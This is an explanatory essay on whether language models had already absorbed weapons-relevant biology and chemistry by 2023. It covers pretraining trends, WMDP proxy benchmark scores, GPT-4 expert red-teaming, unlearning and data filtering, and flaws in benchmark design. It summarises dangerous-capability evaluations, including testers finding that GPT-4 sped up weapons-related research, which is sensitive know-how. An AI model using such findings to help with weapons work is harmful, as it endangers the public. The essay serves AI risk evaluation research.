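# Whether language models had already learned weapons-relevant biology and chemistry before pretraining slowed

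## What would it mean for this knowledge to be saturated?

Large language models learn a good deal of science because their training text includes textbooks, encyclopedias and scientific papers. By 2023 the best models scored high on tests of textbook biology. They also did well on proxy questions, which test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge so that researchers can publish the test without publishing anything dangerous. These scores may mean that models already held most of the biology and chemistry relevant to weapons, and that later training added little except rare facts. Whether that is right depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "saturated" means, because people use the word in several ways.

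### How a model comes to know things

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) describes it as the phase in which a model takes in vast amounts of unlabelled data to learn the patterns of language. Given the words "a honeybee colony normally has one", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, "queen", and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold everything it has learned, to make "queen" slightly more probable in future. The open models used in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) have between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A model learns the fact about queens because many documents mention it, and each mention, in whatever wording, counts as one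 exposure.

Developers track the progress of pretraining by the loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes calculating it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. For example, if a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be 0.77.

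Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers. It includes using human feedback to improve responses and adjust their tone, as TechCentral described in a report on one OpenAI model. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits that stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. A reasoning model is one that has learned in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka says that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training gives it access to that knowledge, though post-training can also hide knowledge. Li found that a policy of refusing certain questions can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points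 on facts it could otherwise have supplied. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, which matters a great deal in this field because developers train models to refuse.

A model uses stored recall when it answers from its parameters alone, and retrieval when it searches the web or reads a document while answering, as many current systems can. The earlier research that Li surveys found that retrieval often succeeds on obscure facts where stored recall fails.

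### A scale of knowledge

"Biology" is too broad to call saturated or unsaturated. Sorting knowledge by where people record it helps, and beekeeping provides a harmless example at every level.

| Level | Where people record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Many textbooks, encyclopedias and websites | A honeybee colony normally has one queen |
| Review article | Surveys that compare many studies | Bees that follow another bee's dance often rely on their own memory of a food source instead |
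| Specialist paper | One study and the few works that cite it | How long the bees of one test apiary danced for a feeder 500 metres away |
| Long-tail fact | A handful of documents, perhaps a single one | The founding year of a village beekeeping club |
| Hands-on skill | Hardly anywhere; people learn it by watching and doing | Judging by the heft of a hive in autumn whether the bees have enough honey for winter |

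The levels run from the textbook to the long tail, roughly from most to least exposure. Li used the same principle to sort 1,400 test questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with the number of web documents mentioning each subject as a guide. The hardest tier includes computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both such a person's subfield and one real piece of their work.

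The levels overlap at the edges. A measurement in a specialist paper is a long-tail fact if nobody repeats it, but stops being one once a hundred later papers do. Exposure is also not quite the same as standing in a field. Li noticed that a model could give entirely different responses about two researchers with similar citation counts. It tended to recognise the one whose work had broad impact and miss the one whose citations were spread across many small papers.

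Hands-on skill does not fit the order. There may be plenty of text about lifting hives, but it leaves out most of what a beekeeper learns by lifting fifty of them.

Li also gives an example of models learning a long-tail fact. For three years, he and some peers asked each new model the same question about a hacking contest that a student Linux group runs at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones, and by April 2026 several companies' models could list challenges from more than one year. This is an anecdote about one contest, and it compares models from different companies, but models were plainly learning some rare information after 2023.

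### Three claims in one

People who say that weapons-relevant knowledge was saturated by 2023 are usually making three claims. The first is that tests no longer separated better models from worse ones. The second is that models already knew nearly all the relevant facts, so more training could add few. The third is that any knowledge models went on to gain no longer mattered for risk.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose two successive models both score 97 on a beekeeping exam of 100 textbook questions. The exam no longer distinguishes them, but the newer model may have learned ten thousand results from specialist papers that the exam doesn't cover. Li argues more generally that many popular tests measure skills such as reasoning, which developers can fit into ever smaller models, whereas an arbitrary fact like a founding year takes up space however capable the model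 is. On his account, flat scores mean that the tests have stopped measuring the part of a model that still grows with size.

A model can also score higher on a hard biology test without having learned more biology. If a question requires combining four textbook facts, a model that knows all four may still fail it until post-training teaches it to work through the steps.

The claim about risk is the most independent of the three. More stored facts might not increase risk, because a user could find them by retrieval anyway or might lack hands-on skill that text can't supply. But risk could also rise without new facts if better reasoning lets a model use the ones it already has. Evidence that knowledge saturated in 2023 therefore would not show that risk stopped rising then.

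Saturation also depends on how specialized the knowledge is. A model can learn nearly everything in the textbooks but very little of the long tail of rarely published details. The view that the knowledge was "already captured" is most plausible if it refers to textbooks and reviews, with later growth mainly in the long tail. Specialist papers fall in between and are harder to classify, because some of their contents recur across a literature and some appear only once.

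### When pretraining slowed, and when it picked up again

The slowdown in pretraining was partial and temporary. It affected the models that companies released more than the largest models they trained, and at OpenAI it ended in early 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first prominent reports of trouble with its successors came in November 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, told Hu and Tong that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three people with inside knowledge told them of delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to beat GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* relayed a report by The Information that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* described similar accounts from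 unnamed employees about Google's next Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. A recurring explanation was a shortage of good training text. These stories relied heavily on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with the performance of Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It showed no clear jump in most measured capabilities, although Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimated that it used roughly ten times as much computing as GPT-4.

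By then the companies had found that post-training models to reason was cheaper to scale than pretraining. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the savings with round numbers. Until then developers had typically used about a hundred times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, say $200 million against $2 million. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training on top of only $20 million of pretraining gave the same performance. OpenAI had limited time and chips and concentrated on post-training a smaller model, so GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5.

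Epoch AI also estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training computation. Over the same period, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. So some developers were still training much bigger models, but for a while the bigger models were not the best ones.

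Analysts in 2025 mostly expected the slowdown in pretraining to be temporary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* called it a pause and attributed it to a shortage of chips and to the gains that reasoning training offered for little compute. The article included an estimate that a pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch AI argued that post-training was growing too fast to remain the low-compute option for much more than another year, after which pretraining would probably grow again.

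Direct evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should share such figures and use them to inform common safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend changed in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

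Even the slow early decline mostly came before the slowdown. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Pachocki's post, gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the whole decline that the fitted line implies up to early 2026, so the loss must have been nearly flat from GPT-4 until then. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes the graph the same way, with little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. GPT-4.5 is the exception. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model of spring 2026, so OpenAI had reached that level of pretraining a year earlier and then built its next products on weaker base models.

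Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may distort this curve. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so uncorrected figures would make the later models look worse than they were and exaggerate the flat stretch of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement; Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it but concedes that the sample of test text is small. A larger problem for biology is that the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A model can become much better at predicting code because its developers trained it on more code, without learning any more biology. The curve therefore can't show when models learned any particular subject, although it does show when pretraining slowed in general.

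Observers also disagree about what happened in 2026. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it more likely that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, around March 2026. Raschka holds that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring next to reinforcement learning. He would like to see the same losses plotted against compute, and without that plot it is hard to tell how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. On any of these accounts, pretraining at OpenAI was improving quickly by the end of 2026. The curve Kaplan published in December shows that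 Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

The earlier slowdown came from chips, data and cost, and nobody designed it to keep knowledge out of models. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

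AI as a whole did not slow down in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127, and the reasoning model o3 had a score of 149.

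### Why the date matters

Slower pretraining can only delay what a model has not yet learned. If GPT-4 and its contemporaries already had the relevant textbook and review knowledge in 2023, the slowdown that followed did not keep it out of models, and any model pretrained to a similar standard since then would probably have it too. If important material was in specialist papers or the long tail of rare sources, the slowdown may have kept it out of models for longer, though any such delay ended at OpenAI in early 2026.

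The same reasoning applies to the limits that developers are now discussing. Pachocki has proposed that they agree not to pass certain levels of loss, among other measures, until they can understand and monitor models well enough to meet a set milestone. Such a limit could keep models from learning what they don't yet know. But it would not remove knowledge from existing models, and, as Kaplan points out, loss does not measure improvements from post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If the same is true of research in general, a cap on pretraining would be a weak safeguard against the misuse of biology that models learned years ago.

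## What did the models of 2023 already know?

The best public evidence on what models knew in 2023 is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions released in March 2024. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested several 2023 models on it. (Nathaniel Li, the first author, is not the Li who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also had outside specialists probe it in open conversation. Together, this evidence suggests that the best model of 2023 knew nearly all of college biology and most of the biology in WMDP, but less than half of the chemistry in WMDP.

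### How specialists wrote the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP, at a cost of more than $200,000. They worked out how somebody might misuse a language model in biology, chemistry or computer security, then wrote questions about the knowledge that person would need. Each question has four options, and at least two experts from different organisations checked it.

WMDP consists entirely of proxy questions, which are meant to indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge without publishing that knowledge. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, which is harmless. They left out the highest level and drew the questions from the middle one, which covers knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, resembles it or forms one component of it. A model that fails these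 questions probably lacks the dangerous knowledge, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has it.

Li and colleagues interpret WMDP scores similarly. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. They also warn that four-choice questions may not reveal hazards that emerge only in longer tasks, and that a fixed set of questions can't cover new threats.

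To screen for sensitive content, experts in each field flagged questions that they thought revealed too much, and the team dropped those immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those subjects. Lawyers then assessed the whole set against US export controls.

The test has two versions, and their scores aren't strictly comparable. The early version has 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. The published release of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The rest are about computer security. The GPT-4 scores below come from the early version, and scores for models tested in 2025 and 2026 come from the release. The difference seems small for biology. Yi-34B, one of the 2023 models, scored 76.3% on the early version and 75.3% on the release, and the smaller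 Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% and 63.7%. The release has only four fewer chemistry questions, although the count doesn't show whether the team rewrote any of the others.

On the beekeeping scale, the biology questions mostly go beyond the textbook. Specialists based them on research papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical literature. But Li and colleagues say that some of the topics consist mainly of knowledge that an unskilled person could find through routine online sources, so it is hard to tell how many of the questions concern long-tail facts.

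### Scores, and how much of them was guesswork

The early version includes results for three models from 2023: GPT-4, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B. Yi-34B is an open model with 34 billion parameters from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Zephyr-7B is an open model with seven billion. All three were released before the questions, so it is unlikely that they were trained on the questions.

Li and colleagues tested the open models by presenting each question with its four options and counting the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The model could not search or reason step by step, so the score reflects stored recall fairly directly. Refusals also have little chance to interfere when a model doesn't have to write anything.

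Guessing does interfere. A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% of four-choice questions right. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score, as a share of all the questions, is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Solving for *k* gives (*s* − 0.25)/0.75, or (score − 25)/75 if the score is a percentage. For example, a model that knows 60 answers on a 100-question exam will guess about ten of the other 40 correctly and score about 70. The correction recovers the 60%, because (70 − 25)/75 = 0.6.

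The table below gives each raw score, followed by the estimated percentage of answers the model actually knew. College biology and virology are subjects from MMLU, an older and more general exam.

| Model | College biology | Virology | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.9 → 92 | 58.2 → 44 | 81.6 → 75 | 59.7 → 46 |
| Yi-34B | 88.2 → 84 | 56.6 → 42 | 76.3 → 68 | 54.4 → 39 |
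| Zephyr-7B | 65.3 → 54 | 52.4 → 37 | 65.5 → 54 | 44.2 → 26 |

GPT-4's 92% on college biology is good evidence that knowledge at this level was close to saturated. Its 75% on proxy biology is high, but the model still didn't know the answers to about 370 of the 1,520 questions. In chemistry, it didn't know the answers to more than half of the questions (about 220 of 412). That is far from saturation, even allowing for sampling error of about five points either way on the raw chemistry score.

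Scores on college biology were also a poor guide to those on proxy biology. Zephyr-7B scored the same on both, but GPT-4 scored 38 points higher than Zephyr-7B on college biology and only a little over 20 points higher on proxy biology. Better models were improving faster on textbook material than on the more advanced proxy material.

Oddly, GPT-4 correctly answered three quarters of the specialist questions, many of them about viruses, but less than half of the questions in a general virology exam. The three models' scores are also much closer together in virology than in college biology. Faulty questions may have lowered all three virology scores, so these scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge.

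The correction for guessing is only approximate, because models seldom guess blindly. If the model in the beekeeping example can rule out two wrong options on each of the 40 questions it can't answer, it will get 20 of them right and score 80, which the correction converts into 73% known instead of 60%. Clues in the wording of the options also raise the estimate, while errors in the answer key lower it by marking right answers wrong. On a test with many giveaway questions, 75% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

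*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a human expert baseline of 60.5% on WMDP biology, or about 47% after correcting for guessing. All the 2025 models in that study beat it, the best with 87.7%, and the study suggests that the test may be saturated and that hazardous biological knowledge has become readily accessible. But Zephyr-7B had already beaten the baseline in 2023 while knowing only about half of the answers. The test covers several specialties, and an expert in one may know little about the others. A model that beats the experts therefore has unusually broad knowledge but can still lack much of what the test covers.

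### The questions that were too sensitive to publish

If the most sensitive questions were also the most obscure, screening them out would have made the test easier. The public scores would then overstate how much models knew about the most sensitive material.

Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had withheld because of their sensitivity. It scored about as well on these as on the public questions. After correcting for guessing, this small open model from 2023 could already answer roughly half of the withheld questions.

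This makes sense if experts flagged questions because the answers were dangerous, regardless of how often they had appeared in print. A sensitive fact can be more widely published than a harmless one, and may appear in hundreds of papers. Leaving sensitive questions out of a public test doesn't mean the answers were missing from the training text.

The check used only 122 questions, so its sampling error is eight or nine points either way. The withheld questions also came from the same process as the public ones, so they cover only what specialists thought to ask and could fit into four options. An important detail that is in one obscure paper, or that nobody has written down, may be missing from both sets.

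In the same paper, Li and colleagues tested unlearning, or altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen kind of knowledge. They adjusted Zephyr-7B to disrupt how it processed text about the proxy topics in biology and computer security. With the early version of the method, its score on proxy biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above chance, while its score on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. Introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. When they repeated the withheld exam after unlearning with a later version of the method, the private and public scores were again similar.

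Proxy biology therefore seems largely separable from college biology inside the model, although it overlaps with basic virology. A model could in principle know college biology without knowing proxy biology, so a score of 94% on college biology doesn't show what it knows about weapons-relevant subjects. The experiment is weaker evidence that the method erases knowledge, since Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

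### What specialists found when they questioned GPT-4

Picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unaided. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model, describes tests of whether GPT-4 could produce answers unaided. The company began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including law, economics, chemistry and biological risk. They had access to early versions of the model, including one with minimal safety measures, so refusals should have hidden less of what it knew.

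For weapons-related subjects, testers chose a set of questions and tried to answer them with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that an important source of risk was the model's ability to supply public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could understand. This is evidence, from a year before WMDP, that GPT-4 had learned some material beyond what textbooks cover.

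The testers also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that would have delayed anyone who relied on them. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and requests for multi-step instructions were especially likely to produce vague or inaccurate ones. The mistakes often sounded convincing. On radioactivity, the model repeated many popular misconceptions.

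A model could score well on WMDP and still give unreliable long answers. Suppose an answer needs ten separate facts and the model has a 75% chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, it will get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup>). At 92% per fact, it would succeed 43% of the time. Real facts aren't independent and some mistakes are harmless, so these figures only illustrate how much the difference between knowing three quarters of a subject and knowing nearly all of it can matter.

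OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for someone to obtain such weapons, since materials and laboratory equipment are also hard to get. It didn't try to estimate how likely misuse was. The system card doesn't give a score, a list of questions or the number of testers who worked on biology and chemistry, and OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of experts introduced biases. The system card supports the claim that GPT-4 knew some hard-to-find science, but it can't show what proportion of that science the model knew. Measuring whether a model's help makes people more capable requires trials with human participants.

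### How small a model can hold this knowledge?

If a model with a few billion parameters could match GPT-4 on WMDP biology, this knowledge would evidently take few parameters to store, and limits on the size of future models would do almost nothing to keep it out. Tests of small models from 2025 suggest this may be possible, though none of the models tested quite matched GPT-4.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested several open models with four to eight billion parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes one more, Qwen 2.5 7B. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has results for larger open models, including CWM, which Meta built mainly for programming. All the scores in this table except GPT-4's are for the later release of WMDP.

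| Model | Parameters (billions) | WMDP biology | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 4 | 63.9 | 52 |
| Zephyr-7B (2023) | 7 | 63.7 | 52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 | 67.3 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 | 72.4 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7 | 73.5 | 65 |
| Yi-34B (2023) | 34 | 75.3 | 67 |
| CWM | 32 | 78.1 | 71 |
| GPT-4 (2023, early version) | undisclosed | 81.6 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 | 86.3 | 82 |

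Qwen 2.5 7B comes within two points of Yi-34B, a model nearly five times its size and about a year older. It scores eight points below GPT-4, which is more than the change of version can explain. After correcting for guessing, its score is about 85% of GPT-4's. Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, now matches the 2023 model Zephyr-7B. Most of GPT-4's proxy biology knowledge therefore fits into a model small enough to run on a good laptop.

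These comparisons probably make the small models look somewhat better than they are. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen some of its questions in training. On a subset of questions that O'Brien and colleagues selected as harder to guess, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 72.4% to 64.6%, and the other models they tested dropped too. But most of the small models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size may have closed more of the gap.

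Size also explains little of the variation among the small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens and stopped at a score of 52.8% because they needed the remaining computing power for other experiments. Other models of about that size scored 15 to 20 points higher, probably because their developers used far more training data. The O'Brien model therefore had enough parameters to learn a good deal more of this knowledge, but too little training.

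The knowledge also seems to come from pretraining. OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3% before post-training and 66.4% afterwards, and Gemma 3 4B went from 61.0% to 63.9%. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about the proxy topics, along with a good deal of other biology, out of their training data and trained versions of their own model on the rest. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models had little of the proxy knowledge but were no worse at unrelated tasks.

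Larger models since GPT-4 have scored only modestly higher in biology. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports 84% for Nova Premier, barely two points above GPT-4's score two years earlier, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The models of 2023 had more left to learn in chemistry than in biology. GPT-4 scored 59.7% in chemistry, compared with 66% for Nova Premier and 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Even CWM, which scored below GPT-4 in biology, scored 64.6% in chemistry, although the margin of error is 4.5 points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives chemistry scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for a group of current models. The weakest is about level with GPT-4. The strongest, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, scores about 71% after correction for guessing, against GPT-4's 46%. The best-known model of 2023 therefore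 still lacked a substantial part of the proxy chemistry. The Beam tests scored models on the probabilities they gave to the answers, without letting them reason first, which suggests that much of the improvement came from facts the newer models had stored. GLM-5.3 still scores lower in chemistry than GPT-4 did in biology three years earlier.

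## Do flat scores mean that models stopped learning?

Scores in proxy biology have risen only a little since 2023, from GPT-4's 81.6% on WMDP to 87.7% for the best model tested in 2025. Models may have had little left to learn, but flaws in a test can also keep scores flat. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model loses points. If the options give away the answers, weak models score nearly as well as strong ones. If there are too few hard questions, better models can't score much higher. Researchers have found all three problems in biology tests.

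### Mistakes in the answer key

GPT-4's oddly low score of 58.2% on MMLU's virology exam was probably due to faults in the exam. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen experts review 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's original source, judged whether the wording and options were clear, and then decided whether the answer key gave the only correct answer.

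In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. The answer key was wrong for 33 of them. Another 14 had unclear wording, four had no right answer, four had more than one, and two had garbled options. Many of the questions with wrong keys are easy, such as one on the description of a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the exam's compilers copied questions from their source, usually a textbook.

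| MMLU subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Key names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 |
| High school biology | 5 | 2 |
| College biology | 2 | 1 |
| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 |
| All of MMLU (estimate) | 6.5 | 1.4 |

A model that knew everything about virology would get the 43 sound questions right but, barring luck, would miss the 33 with wrong answer keys and the four with no right answer. Even with full marks on the other 20, it would score only 63%. The ten leading models in the study scored between 55% and 60%, so further learning could not have raised their scores much. On the sound questions alone, they scored between 86% and 93%.

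GPT-4 scored 60% on all the questions and 86% on the sound ones. After correction for guessing, it knew about 81% of the answers to the sound questions, whereas the full exam had suggested 44%. The 81% is in line with the 75% that GPT-4 knew of proxy biology, so the oddity largely disappears.

The new figure is rough. With 43 questions, the difference between 86% and 93% is three answers. Reviewers also agreed less about virology than about chemistry. At least one of the paper's other scores can't be right, because the paper gives GPT-4 91% on all 100 human sexuality questions but 43% on the 83 sound ones. The virology result is more believable because all ten models show the same large jump.

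Faulty answer keys can also help show whether a model has seen the test. A model that understands the subject should usually disagree with a wrong key, but in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that models had memorised the exam.

The college biology result matters most for the claim about 2023. With only two faulty questions in 100, a model could score close to 98% on the exam, so GPT-4's 93.9% is good evidence of what it had learned. MMLU's college chemistry exam is much less reliable, but that doesn't affect GPT-4's low score in proxy chemistry, which came from WMDP.

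WMDP probably has some errors too. The best model of 2025 missed about 157 of the 1,273 biology questions, so no more than about one in eight can have a wrong answer key, unless the model had memorised wrong answers from a leaked copy. If WMDP had faults at MMLU's overall rate, about 83 of the 1,273 questions would be faulty, enough to account for half of the misses. The best models may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear.

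### Options that give away the answer

Someone who always picks the longest option will get 46% of the WMDP biology questions right without reading them. This is probably because question writers add qualifications to make the right answer strictly true, and wrong answers don't need those qualifications.

To find questions with clues like this, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the four answer options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what random guessing would give. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a harder-to-guess version of the test. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result, because the model that guessed best, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before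 WMDP's release.

How much a model seems to know depends heavily on which questions it is asked. The 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the other 868. Its score on the whole test, 52.8%, suggests that it knew 37% of the answers, while its score on the 868 suggests 24%. A version trained on strictly filtered data had little of the relevant knowledge but still got 49% of the guessable questions right.

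Some of the questions they removed did test knowledge, however. Suppose that a beekeeping exam offers these options:

- Drones collect most of the nectar.
- Workers feed the larvae.
- The queen guards the entrance.
- Drones build the comb.

Anyone who knows about bees will choose the option about workers without seeing the question, because it is the only true statement. The method can't distinguish this use of knowledge from picking the longest option. The 868 questions therefore probably require more difficult knowledge than the full set, as well as being harder to guess, and the share that the model really knew is probably between 24% and 37%.

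Another solution is to show the model each question without the answer options, so that it cannot compare them. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the 1,076 questions that still made sense in that form. They measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Models trained on filtered data then scored about as well as chance, so most of their remaining success on the ordinary test had probably come from clues in the options.

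Guessable questions compress the scores of imperfect models, though a perfect model can still score 100%. If some answer keys are also wrong, the whole range of scores can be narrow. Imagine a 100-question exam in which 30 questions give away the answer, ten have wrong keys and 60 are sound. A model that knows nothing will get the 30 giveaways and, by guessing, about 15 of the sound questions and two or three of the faulty ones, for a score of 47 or 48. A model that knows everything will score 90. The difference is only about 42 points, so learning another tenth of the subject adds about four.

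### Too few hard questions

A test with a perfect key and no clues can still stop separating models if most of its questions are too easy for them. Psychometricians, who study how exams work, have a way to measure this called item response theory. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to language models. In the version they used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

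P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

The formula also tells us how much an answer reveals about the model's ability. This is the question's information:

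information = a²P(1 − P).

The term P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. If a model is almost certain to answer correctly, a correct answer reveals very little.

If a question has *a* = 1 and its difficulty matches the model's ability, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the question is four units too easy, P is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.982, and the information is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018, which is about one-fourteenth as much. A question four units too hard gives the same amount of information as one four units too easy.

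| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

The middle column shows how steady improvement can look like a plateau. On an exam of questions like this, a model gains 23 points when its ability rises from 0 to 1, but only three when it rises from 3 to 4. With 100 questions, sampling error is about two points, so the three-point gain would be hard to tell from luck.

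Adding more easy questions does little to make the estimate of a model's ability more precise. The information from separate questions adds up, and the uncertainty in the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred questions matched to the model's ability give a total of 25 and an uncertainty of 0.2 units. A hundred questions that are four units too easy give a total of 1.8 and an uncertainty of about 0.75, which is what about seven well-matched questions would give.

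Scoring four-choice tests requires another term to account for guessing, which reduces the information from a well-matched question from 0.25 to 0.15. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a guessing term rarely improved their results, but they scored written replies, which are harder to get right by guessing than WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

Researchers estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, along with each model's ability, from a large table of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with the responses of up to 192 models to eight tests of safety and truthfulness. Some questions discriminated about ten times as sharply as others in the same test. For several of the tests, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to recover its score on the full test. These results show that a few of a test's questions may provide most of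 the information about a model's ability, although none of the eight tests measures biology.

Estimates of how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones can be unstable when few models have taken the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves. On one test, the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other, or 68% after a statistical adjustment. A list of a test's most informative questions therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included.

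The same table of answers can help to find faulty questions. If stronger models get a question wrong more often than weaker ones do, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) develops this idea for a simple statistical model in which all questions separate stronger from weaker models equally well. Models that get one question right should then be more likely to get any other right, and a question that breaks this pattern is more likely to be invalid. Experts would still need to check the suspicious questions, but that is much less work than reviewing thousands.

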